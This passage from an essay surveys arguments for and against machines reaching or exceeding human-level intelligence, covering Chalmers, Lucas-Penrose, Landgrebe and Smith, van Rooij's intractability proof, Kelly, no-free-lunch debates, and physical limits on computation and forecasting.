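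The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is another clue to how many unlikely steps it required. If evolution had to complete n very unlikely steps in order, the chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to t^n. When n is large, most of the planets that succeed therefore do so shortly before they become uninhabitable. Earth will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years, with about 1.1 billion left, so intelligence arrived after 80% of the available time. With seven steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would produce intelligence that early. With 100 steps, only about one in five billion would.

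Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably only a few hard steps, and at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the calculation limits only the number of hard steps, and a single one could still have been almost impossibly unlikely. Intelligence also appeared fairly late, which is some evidence that it wasn't very easy to evolve.

Overall, they think the evolutionary argument still has moderate support under one assumption and strong support under the other. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption, but in his reply he relies mainly on emulation and gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role. That makes sense, because someone who copies an existing brain doesn't have to repeat the search that produced it.

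Engineers also couldn't rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons at any one time. A computer would have to perform 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations a second to simulate a billion years of them in one year, using simple model neurons that each need 1,000 operations per simulated second. Their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the model neurons are. The fastest computer when they wrote performed about 10^16. At the rate of progress they cite, another century would raise that to only about 10^31.

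Engineers could save a great deal of computation by selecting directly for intelligence, whereas much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom say no one knows whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Evolving intelligence on a 2012 supercomputer would have been hopeless with a saving of 5 orders of magnitude, but feasible with 25 for much of their range of estimates of the computation required.

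### If the steps run out

Chalmers gets from AI+ to AI++ by using I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines will design one better than itself. This step requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that each improvement might be much smaller than the one before. Suppose the first makes a machine 10% more capable, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The machine would keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% more capable than it was at the start.

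In his reply, Chalmers says McDermott has overlooked a definition. Chalmers's argument counts an improvement as a new step only if it is at least as large as the first, so a shrinking series doesn't qualify. This is correct but doesn't help much, since McDermott can doubt that enough steps of that size exist. Chalmers's better answer is that "small finite extendibility is enough" to get from AI to AI+. A series that began with a machine equal to the best human and ended 21% higher would still have passed the human level. Shrinking steps are therefore a stronger objection to the claim that machines will go far beyond us than to the claim that they can go beyond us at all.

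*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) criticises the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports the thesis by arguing that the difference in intelligence between Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing can't show that returns stay high later, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both criticisms seem right. But Thorstad is arguing against rapid and sustained growth, and he says his reasons for doubt, which include diminishing returns, don't make such growth physically impossible.

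A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument. It defines a superteacher as someone better at all kinds of teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. People have been training teachers for thousands of years without such an explosion. Chalmers suggests that the capacity of the human brain may limit what each generation can gain. Machine designers can replace the hardware as well as the training, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that an activity can be applied to itself without causing runaway improvement.

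It would be a remarkable coincidence if human intelligence were the highest level possible, and this is the main reason to think it isn't. Humans are the first species on Earth to build a technological civilisation, and they did so only recently. McDermott, despite his doubts, agrees that it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed for civilisation were also the most that is possible. AI Impacts adds that our ancestors' brains had to run on scarce food and fit through the birth canal. A brain that stopped growing because of these constraints has not obviously reached the limit of possible intelligence.

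We might still be stuck on a local maximum, where every small change makes a design worse although much better designs exist elsewhere. Evolution has trouble escaping a local maximum because it proceeds by small changes, each of which has to survive. Engineers can abandon a design and start again with a different one, which Chalmers calls "hill-leaping", but some designs might still be out of their reach.

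Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, but he thinks speed and numbers might produce something close to it even if no machine could have better ideas than ours. He imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Such a being would have to work about 160 million times as fast as they did.

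### No date and no price

If brains are physical and none of the proposed impossibility proofs works, machines with human-level intelligence are possible in principle. Machines that surpass people in general are very probably possible too, because otherwise evolution must have stopped at the limit of possible intelligence by chance. The case for a machine as far above us as we are above mice is weaker, since it depends on a long series of improvements that nobody has observed.

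None of this shows that anyone could afford to build such a machine. In 1980, physicists in California turned a tiny amount of bismuth into gold, which showed that the alchemists' goal of making gold from another metal was possible. But the process cost vastly more than the gold was worth.

AI Impacts and Chalmers both predict that superhuman AI will be built, which requires more premises than the claim that it is possible. AI Impacts argues that superhuman AI would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market, which gives people a strong incentive to build it. It considers this step relatively uncertain, because building such AI could have social or legal consequences that cancel the incentive. Chalmers assumes that there are no "defeaters", or obstacles that would prevent it, and he thinks the most likely ones are decisions by humans or machines not to go ahead.

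The argument also does not imply a date, and its supporters have forecast very different ones. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. The dates differ partly because the forecasters were extrapolating different things. Yudkowsky projected trends in computer hardware, while Kurzweil estimated when people would be able to emulate a whole brain. Chalmers thought the biggest obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and he knew of no trend he could use to predict when someone would find them.

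## Arguments that machines cannot reach or pass human level

Critics of the engineer's argument object to different parts of it. J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose, and the team of Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no machine could match a human mind. Iris van Rooij and her colleagues claim to have proved that training on examples of human behaviour cannot produce a machine that does, which would leave other methods open. Kevin Kelly and Ted Chiang dispute the last step, from human level to beyond it.

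### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions and rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent system S that can handle basic arithmetic, one can write a statement that amounts to "This statement cannot be proved in S". If S proved this statement, it could also prove that the proof exists, which contradicts the statement. A consistent S therefore can't prove the statement, so the statement is true. Philosophers call it the Gödel sentence of S.

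Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used this result to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine works by fixed rules, so the arithmetic it can produce corresponds to what some formal system can prove.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine can't produce.
3. A human being can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

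Programmers could add the sentence the machine cannot prove to its assumptions, but that would make it a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Lucas thought he could repeat the argument against any machine proposed as a model of the mind.

The third premise is the weakest. A person can see that if S is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but S can prove that much itself. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person has to know that S is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if human minds are such systems, people can't prove theirs and have no advantage over the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before Lucas's article appeared.

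People may also be inconsistent. Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes, which we drop when we notice them. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so he thought an inconsistent machine would believe anything, whereas people don't. But a contradiction could lie so deep in someone's beliefs that she never draws any conclusions from it. Lucas also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all, but even if we do, the assumption could be false.

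A different objection, from Paul Benacerraf, is that a person would need a full description of the rules her mind follows to write down her own Gödel sentence, and those rules may be too complicated for anyone to understand. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help her. It is odd to rely on computers when arguing that minds are superior to machines, and Lucas still has to assume that the whole team could understand the rules.

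People have blind spots like the machine's. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and everyone else can say so.

Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his version. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove it, so F doesn't capture all my reasoning. This version depends on the premise that I know my reasoning is sound, which is doubtful because even mathematicians have published many false proofs.

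Logicians have mostly been unconvinced that Gödel's theorems show the mind to be more than a machine. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, rejects both versions of the argument and concludes, as he says Gödel did, that the theorems alone don't show this. Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, calls the argument a "thoroughly dead horse".

Even if Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem succeeded, it would do little to rule out superintelligence. Lucas claimed only that the mind is better than a machine in one respect "and therefore different". A machine could fail to prove one sentence about itself, its Gödel sentence, and still do better mathematics than any mathematician. The theorem also restricts only machines that never contradict themselves, which excludes a chatbot that invents tax rules. If human mathematicians reach the truth by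 fallible guesswork, a machine could guess too, and it could then assert its own Gödel sentence as easily as Lucas could.

### Brains as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, rely on the mathematics of complex systems. Saba (2022), in a review of the book, called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". In outline, it goes like this:

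1. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
2. Mathematics can't model complex systems well enough to predict what they will do.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human system in software, which requires such a model.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

They use "complex system" to mean a system that has interdependent parts, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, and behaves differently in different contexts. They contrast it with a "logic system", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture.

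*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the second premise in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The paper uses a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how the two averages can differ. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Across many players, the average grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so she loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the typical player has 52p after 100 rounds, while the average is about £13,000 because a few very lucky players hold nearly all the money.

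Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can ever collect an adequate sample of human behaviour for machine learning, because that behaviour and its surroundings are always changing. The usual guarantee that a trained system will perform well on new cases assumes that they come from the same source as the training examples. If the world keeps changing, a low error rate in training does not guarantee a low error rate on new cases. They think relying on it is a mistake comparable to predicting what will happen to one player from the average across all players.

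### Whether anyone needs a perfect model

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, distinguishes a logical "cannot", meaning that no mathematical method could ever do the job, from an epistemic one, meaning that nobody currently knows a method that does. Landgrebe and Smith claim the first and compare their result to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, but Rapaport finds no such proof in the book, only statements about "existing" mathematics and "known" types of model. Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but add that leading figures, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, ruled out the revolution that would be needed. Rapaport objects that this is an appeal to authority.

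Smith told his university that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution of greater significance than the invention of calculus (University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the*, 2022). If a discovery could remove the barriers, they are practical ones, however unlikely the discovery. The 2026 paper argues that nobody could obtain the equations for a brain's dynamics, or measure the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles. It doesn't claim that the dynamics would be uncomputable if we knew them, and it even accepts that a brain could be simulated in principle though we can't get the model in practice. It nevertheless concludes that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

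The third premise, that engineers need such a model, is the weakest. Rapaport points out that people built steam engines without being able to analyse them completely. A self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, who aren't perfect either, and it can do that without a mathematical proof of safety. People get through the day with partial and often mistaken ideas of the world, and Rapaport sees no reason why a machine couldn't do the same. He compares the argument to claiming that a ladder is the only way to reach the moon and that no ladder is long enough.

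Chatbots are the most obvious example of something engineers built without such a model. Engineers chose a type of network and a training procedure, which adjusted the network's internal numbers until its output fitted the examples. According to Rapaport, the book held that it was impossible "to even begin to collect" the data for a network that could respond appropriately to any conversation taken as a whole. He thought ChatGPT arguably responded this way by 2024, though he also thought it didn't understand what it was saying.

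Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is itself an implicit mathematical model, and that it captures part of the system, such as mostly correct syntax. Supporters of neural networks often cite a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem assumes a fixed target function and doesn't mean that training will find the right network. Both points are correct, but they show only that the theorem doesn't guarantee success.

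Landgrebe and Smith also distrust the test scores that impress people like the engineer. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, which found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith admit that a bad test is no evidence that machines lack the ability. But they predict that tests with constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training. They also say that models achieve "measurable, if more modest" results on tests designed to resist this kind of leakage. These two claims seem to conflict, unless those tests also leaked.

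People, like machines, have no guarantee that the future will resemble the past they learned from. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains still respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They are also strict materialists, so on their view a physical system does what mathematics can't model, and evolution produced that system without modelling anything. They need to explain why engineers, who can also vary, test and select without a full theory, could never do the same. They answer that everything a computer runs is a mathematical model, and that no such model can capture a complex system as a whole. But that leads back to Rapaport's question of whether a machine has to capture the whole system to do a person's work.

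Their conclusion may also be too broad. In the 2026 paper they say that all of inanimate nature is complex in their sense, and count even a shaken bottle of water as non-ergodic. Engineers still design ships and pipes for moving water, because they need only approximations relevant to the job.

### Vitalism and perpetual motion

People who think superintelligent AI is possible often compare their critics to the vitalists, who believed that living things depend on a special force that ordinary matter lacks. Many chemists once thought that only organisms could make the compounds found in organisms. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, without a kidney. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could turn sugar into alcohol without any living cells. Biologists went on to explain more of life by chemistry, and almost none now believe in a vital force. Rapaport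 alludes to this history when he asks whether people have "some mysterious, vitalistic ability" that machines can't have.

The vitalists were right that nobody could then explain how a body makes its chemicals, but wrong to conclude that no chemical explanation existed. Anyone who argues that nobody will ever be able to build a mind because nobody knows how to build one now reasons in the same way.

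But the analogy can't show that the critics of AI are wrong, because other analogies support them. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to perpetual motion, and the people who doubted perpetual motion were right. Two AI researchers whom Rapaport quotes, Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, reply that well-established physical laws count against perpetual motion, while AGI appears possible according to all known science. This is a better argument than either comparison because it depends on whether any such law counts against AGI, not on which episode of history AI resembles.

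The vitalism analogy also fits some critics badly. Landgrebe and Smith think the brain is too complicated to copy, not that it contains a special force. Wöhler's success would be weak evidence against their view, since he made one fairly simple chemical and not a living cell. Someone who doubts human-level AI can similarly argue that a chess program is far simpler than a human mind.

### Learning human behaviour from data

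In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) differ from Landgrebe and Smith in offering a formal proof. They claim it shows that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that even moderately large cases would take impractically long. A program that had to try every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices, at a billion a second, would take about 40 trillion years. Van Rooij told Computable, a Dutch-language technology outlet, that creating AGI with human-level cognition is "impossible".

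The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under highly idealised conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and what a human did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than a set length, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the condition as

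Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation and A(s) is what the program does in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that would be human-like in that situation, so |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The last term, ε(n), is a small margin that may shrink as the problem size n grows, but not too quickly. If 1,000 replies are possible and 10 are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only a little better. She is even allowed to fail to find such a program on most attempts. The requirement is deliberately weak, because a proof that she can't meet it would also rule out meeting any stricter one.

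To show that she can't, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already consider intractable. Someone receives a supply of examples with yes-or-no labels and is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which is true.

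Suppose Ingenia had a learning machine that always succeeded. She could feed it the labelled examples in place of human behaviour and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat a coin toss, the labels would be predictable, and otherwise they wouldn't, so she would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. The theorem uses this kind of argument, called a reduction, to show that the learning problem is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. It is widely believed, but unproven, that no such method exists. If that is right, her machine can't exist either.

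### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy thinks the mistake is in the data. Ingenia's machine was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof lets the examples come from any source that a computer could sample efficiently. A machine might learn human behaviour very well but fail on examples from other sources. Similarly, a child who could learn any human language might be unable to break a cipher, but that wouldn't show that human languages are unlearnable.

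Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess, which exclude almost every possible list of moves. If the machine must handle data from any source, the proof works, but it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known for decades.

He supports this by showing that the same argument would rule out things machines can already do. The proof never uses any fact about human behaviour, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and prove that no machine can learn to classify the photographs. Machines learned to do that more than a decade ago. The same method would also "prove" that no machine can learn the trivial task of telling pictures of above-average brightness from darker ones.

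Van Rooij and her colleagues stress that they allow only data that an efficient process can sample. Guerzhoy answers that this still admits vast amounts of data that no human would produce, including the output of hash functions. The summary in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, puts the result more cautiously than the paper's abstract. It reports that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

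Engineers always make such assumptions. Every learning system has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others, and the networks that first did well on ImageNet had one that suited natural images. A repaired proof would have to show that no bias suits human behaviour. That seems unlikely, because children learn human behaviour within a few years. But children presumably inherit a suitable bias from evolution, and Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find one.

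Another way to repair the proof might be to argue that some of what people do may really be unlearnable, because they can carry out algorithms, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that the written steps may make learning easier if the data includes them. Neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict the result when someone encrypts a message with a secret key, so failing at this wouldn't make a machine less than human-level.

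As it stands, the theorem gives no reason to think that human behaviour can't be learned, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it can. Even a repaired version would apply only to machines that learn from examples of what people do, not to brain emulation or to machines that learn by trial and error. A superhuman machine also doesn't have to behave like a person, since a program could do the accountant's work better than she does without reproducing her mistakes.

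Some well-known doubts about present systems also concern a single method of building AI. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had both said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not a path to human-level intelligence. Both are trying to build more capable AI with other methods or additional components. If they are right, the accountant's doubts may apply to her chatbot but not to machines in general.

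### Intelligence without a single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, *Wired* founding editor Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, so nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and he expects AI to produce many strange new kinds of mind that are not necessarily above ours.

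It is plausible that intelligence has no single scale, but it doesn't follow that machines can't be more intelligent than people. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a direct reply to this argument, uses the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit. These are separate skills, but every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them, and so is better at playing centre field. A machine could be more intelligent than people in the same sense.

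A commenter on the post objects that we can list the skills a centre fielder needs much better than we can list those that intelligence requires. But the definition of superintelligence concerns performance on tasks, not hidden mental faculties, and people can list tasks from the work they already do. The definition also allows exceptions, so a machine could still qualify if an animal outperformed it at a task such as finding acorns.

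Kelly's argument about trade-offs is better. He says engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised machine would. He adds that machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. All this may be true, but to pass human level, a general machine would have to beat people, not specialised machines. A phone takes worse photos than a professional camera and is a less powerful computer than a workstation, but it is still better than its owner at arithmetic, remembering numbers and finding the way home.

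Kelly also claims that truly human-like thought at a useful speed would need something like living brain tissue. Princeton CITP answers that a superintelligence need not think as we do, since it "only needs to outperform us". Kelly himself notes that aircraft fly with propellers and fixed wings, a method not found in nature.

Finally, Kelly asks why human intelligence couldn't already be the maximum. He says temperature, space and time are finite, so intelligence presumably is too. But the limit could be far above human level. Whether it's possible to do better than the best humans depends on the task.

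### No free lunch and the meaning of "general"

Some critics appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorems show that no learning or search method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose you have seen the sequence 1, 1, 1 and must guess whether the next digit is 1 or 0. Only two four-digit sequences of ones and zeros begin this way, 1111 and 1110. If every sequence is equally likely, the rule "expect more of the same" is right half the time, and so is the opposite rule. Experience therefore helps only if some patterns are more common than others.

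*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, uses the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that require a system to do anything computable. It also argues that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share falls towards zero.

The theorem is a sound objection to a machine that is good at everything, but it applies equally to people, who would also do no better than chance when averaged across all possible problems. It therefore can't place a limit at the human level. The tasks people care about are a tiny and unusual selection from all possible ones, and a machine could be better suited to them than we are.

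LeCun and Hassabis argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, at which "we suck" because we don't have enough memory to search through many possible lines of play.

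Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he said that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains approximate such a system. He found it amazing that people, who evolved for hunting and gathering, had managed to invent chess, let alone the 747.

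LeCun and his co-authors replied in a paper that they doubt brains are approximately universal computers. Even if brains were, they say, people's limited time, memory and attention would let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that beats him.

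Hassabis is largely describing what a mind could learn with unlimited resources, while LeCun is describing what it can do with the resources it has. Neither position counts against superhuman machines. If anything, LeCun's supports their possibility, because humans are specialised and have small working memories, so they are unlikely to be the best possible at every task they care about. His paper rejects the term AGI but proposes as a goal AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do.

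### Making something smarter than oneself

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts that a machine, once intelligent, could make itself or its successors more intelligent. He argues that plenty of people have an IQ of 130 and some have an IQ of 160, but none of them has been able to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than producing a genius. Nor can they make animals more intelligent. The newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective quotes this argument but describes it as rather simplistic.

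Chiang's argument assumes that improving a person is a fair test of the ability to build a better mind, but nobody can rebuild a brain part by part the way programmers can rebuild a program. Programmers have also built chess programs that easily beat them, so people can build something better than themselves at a task without being able to improve each other. Chiang's examples are stronger evidence against Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which ties the ability to design intelligent systems to intelligence. People with an IQ of 160 have had living brains to study for as long as there have been scientists, but their intelligence alone hasn't enabled them to improve one.

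## How much room there is above human performance

Kevin Kelly asked why human intelligence couldn't already be the maximum. We can partly answer this with numbers, by comparing brains with other hardware and with the limits of physics, and by comparing human performance on particular tasks with the best possible. Machines have a huge advantage in most of the hardware comparisons, but people already do some tasks as well as any system could, and on others chance or chaos limits everyone.

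### Neurons and chips

| | Human brain | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | At most a few hundred times a second | About 2 billion times a second |
| Signal speed | At most hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second for light |
| Size of one part | Neuron cell body, roughly 10–20 micrometres across | Transistor, roughly 0.1 micrometres including the space around it |
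| Size of the whole | Has to fit in a skull | Can fill a warehouse |
| Power | About 20 watts | Up to 700 watts for one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022 |
| Copying | Nobody knows how | Minutes to hours |

AI Impacts takes its speed figures from Bostrom, who estimated that electronic components switch about ten million times faster than the brain's and carry signals about a million times faster. Even at 300 metres a second, a nerve signal needs half a millisecond to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 150 kilometres in that time, so a signal could cross a computer the size of a city faster than a nerve signal crosses a brain.

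Comparing the number of parts in a chip and a brain is less informative. An H100 chip has about 80 billion transistors, nearly as many as a brain has neurons, but a transistor is a simple switch, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of connections that change as the brain learns.

The advantage in copying may matter most. A model of a trillion 16-bit numbers takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. The accountant took years to qualify, and every trainee in her office must too.

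The brain's greatest advantage over computers is its energy efficiency. It supports human-level thought on 20 watts, so the large amount of electricity AI uses today reflects current designs, not a physical minimum for thinking.

### What speed can't buy

Faster hardware does not by itself produce better thought. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that checks every possibility must do 35 times as much work to look one turn further ahead. A computer ten million times faster can look only log(10^7)/log(35), or about 4.5, turns further. Clever programs get more out of the same speed by skipping most of the bad moves, but that improvement comes from the method. A weak player with ten million times as long to think would still misjudge the positions at the end of each sequence of moves.

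Other work has to wait for the outside world. If a drug takes one year to design and nine years to test, an infinitely fast designer would shorten the project from ten years to nine.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala notes that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, and that this limit on working memory seems to restrict how well they reason. Adding memory chips to a computer that simulated a brain wouldn't raise the limit, which may depend on how the brain's networks separate relevant information from irrelevant. Sotala also repeats Yudkowsky's observation that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. A modest increase in hardware, combined with better organisation, apparently produced a very large gain.

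### The limits physics sets

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that a computer must use to erase information. A bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one and the bit's entropy, a measure of disorder, falls by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, which requires heat of at least

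E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the bound is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

An H100 performs about 10^15 simple 16-bit calculations a second. It draws 700 watts, so each calculation uses 7 × 10^−13 joules, about 240 million times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit. But each calculation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. Engineers are unlikely to reach the minimum, because a circuit that is both fast and reliable needs a margin above thermal noise. In principle, a computer that never erases information could use less than the minimum, but nobody has built a competitive one.

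The speed of light is a tighter constraint. In one tick of a 2-gigahertz clock, light travels 15 centimetres. A message across a 100-metre warehouse takes more than 650 ticks, and one halfway around the world takes at least 67 milliseconds. A very large computer can't act as a single quick mind unless its distant parts do most of their work separately. But even a warehouse-sized computer could have much shorter internal delays than a brain.

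So physics leaves a great deal of room for more computation. It doesn't follow that every task rewards it.

### Three kinds of ceiling

People already do some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, as well as they can be done. AI Impacts adds everyday tasks like writing down a phone number or choosing lunch from a menu, which a superintelligence wouldn't do much better.

Go, by contrast, evidently had a lot of room above the best humans. DeepMind reported in 2017 that the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, had an Elo rating of 3,739, while its successor AlphaGo Zero had 5,185. The Elo formula predicts that the older program would win about one game in 4,100 against the newer one. The exact number is doubtful, because the ratings come mostly from games between programs, but AlphaGo Zero did win all 100 of its games against the older version. Nobody knows how much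 more room there is above AlphaGo Zero.

Chaos limits long-range weather forecasting, as it does predictions of a double pendulum, and no amount of intelligence can remove it. If errors in measuring today's weather doubled every two days, instruments twice as precise would add only two days to the useful range, and instruments a thousand times as precise would add about twenty. In the real atmosphere, extra precision helps even less, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. Forecasts become random about 15 days out, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

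Chance sets a similar limit on forecasting events, and the Brier score makes it possible to say what the limit is. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 2(q − o)², where q is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. If an event really has probability p, the best possible forecast is p itself, and its average score is

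p × 2(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × 2p² = 2p(1 − p)

For an event with a 70% chance, the best possible average score is 0.42. But someone with more information might know that the chance in this particular case is 95%, which lowers the best average score to 0.095. Some of the error that one forecaster attributes to luck may therefore come from missing information that another forecaster could obtain.

### When practice helps

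People may perform poorly at a task because it is impossible or because they never had a proper chance to learn it. Sotala reviews research on expertise that helps distinguish these explanations. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed professions in which experts perform well, including chess masters, weather forecasters and accountants, and professions in which they perform badly, including stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Experts in the first group mostly face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst may never find out.

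Two other psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, added that feedback is useless unless the domain contains stable patterns to learn. They thought long-range political forecasting contained almost none, because the experts in a long study by Philip Tetlock had done no better than newspaper readers. They asked readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, which would surely have changed the twentieth century, though nobody could say how.

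Tetlock later organised forecasting tournaments over shorter periods, and the best participants, whom he called superforecasters, did much better than the rest. Sotala reports that their Brier score was 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the others, and 0.07 at the end of the second. The questions changed, so the improvement may not all be skill. But the 0.07 does show that the second year's questions weren't very random, because even a perfect forecaster would average that score on events that were about 96% certain. Someone who had seen only the ordinary participants' scores would have greatly underestimated how well such events could be predicted.

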